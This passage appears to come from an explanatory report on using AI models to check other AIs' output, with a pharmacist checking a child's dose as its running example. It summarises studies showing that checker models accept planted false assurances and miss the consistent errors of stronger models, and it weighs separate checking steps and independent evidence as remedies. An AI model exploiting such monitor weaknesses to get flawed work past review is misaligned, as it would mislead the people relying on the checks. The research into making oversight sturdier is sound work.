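The models could often have exposed the false assurances but didn't check them. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false warnings and 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each note in a separate step, it rejected 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. The pharmacist's assistant, and perhaps the pharmacist, could likewise accept a note in the child's record that reads "weight confirmed at triage" without checking it.

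Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims initially raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new code the gain was only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. A separate checking step worked better. On unseen code, the researchers had deepseek-chat check every note first, then showed it which notes the code contradicted. This raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

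### Errors that look consistent

AI checkers also miss more mistakes when a stronger model makes them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to spot. Strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason from it consistently, as in the dose calculation based on the wrong weight. Both the checkers and the models they check have improved since this study.

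Even a checker who notices a problem may not know what it is. In FindTheFlaws, experienced programmers read arguments about whether a program worked. They correctly judged whether an argument's verdict was right in 92% of cases. When the verdict was wrong, they identified the same fault as the reference answer 60% of the time. When the verdict was right but the reason for it was wrong, they did so 26% of the time. Two people can describe different real faults in the same argument, so the 60% and 26% figures probably understate how much the programmers understood.

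Recchia and colleagues found a similar gap in some AI models. On difficult science problems, GPT-4o told sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as two other leading models of the time, but it was much worse at identifying the error. An assistant with this weakness might correctly flag the child's dose but wrongly attribute the problem to the arithmetic, and the pharmacist might then ignore its next flag.

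### Giving the assistant different evidence

An assistant is most useful for catching a wrong record when it has evidence that the original AI and the reviewer haven't used. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 children have a wrong recorded weight. An assistant that only rereads the weight field will approve all 20.

Now suppose the assistant compares each child's weight with their weights from earlier visits, and flags 80% of the wrong weights and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 65 children, 16 of whom have a wrong weight. Staff could reweigh all 65 in about five and a half hours, and four wrong weights would remain among the other 935 children. These figures are invented. The method would work much less well if staff had copied the earlier weights into the new records, because a single mistake could then appear at every visit.

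If the record is right and the AI has misread it, an assistant needs only that record to find the mistake. Liu and Gao's results suggest making it a separate step to check the AI's output against the record, since an assistant may otherwise accept a reassuring note without looking at the record.

The assistant may also help more by showing its evidence than by giving its opinion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. The pharmacist's assistant could show her "29 kg last year, 70 kg today" without saying whether the dose is safe.

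Different evidence helps only if the reviewer can use it. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers could search the whole web, but many knew too little law or surgery to recognise what contradicted the AI. The pharmacist needs no special knowledge to see that the two weights are hard to reconcile, and someone at the clinic can weigh the child again.
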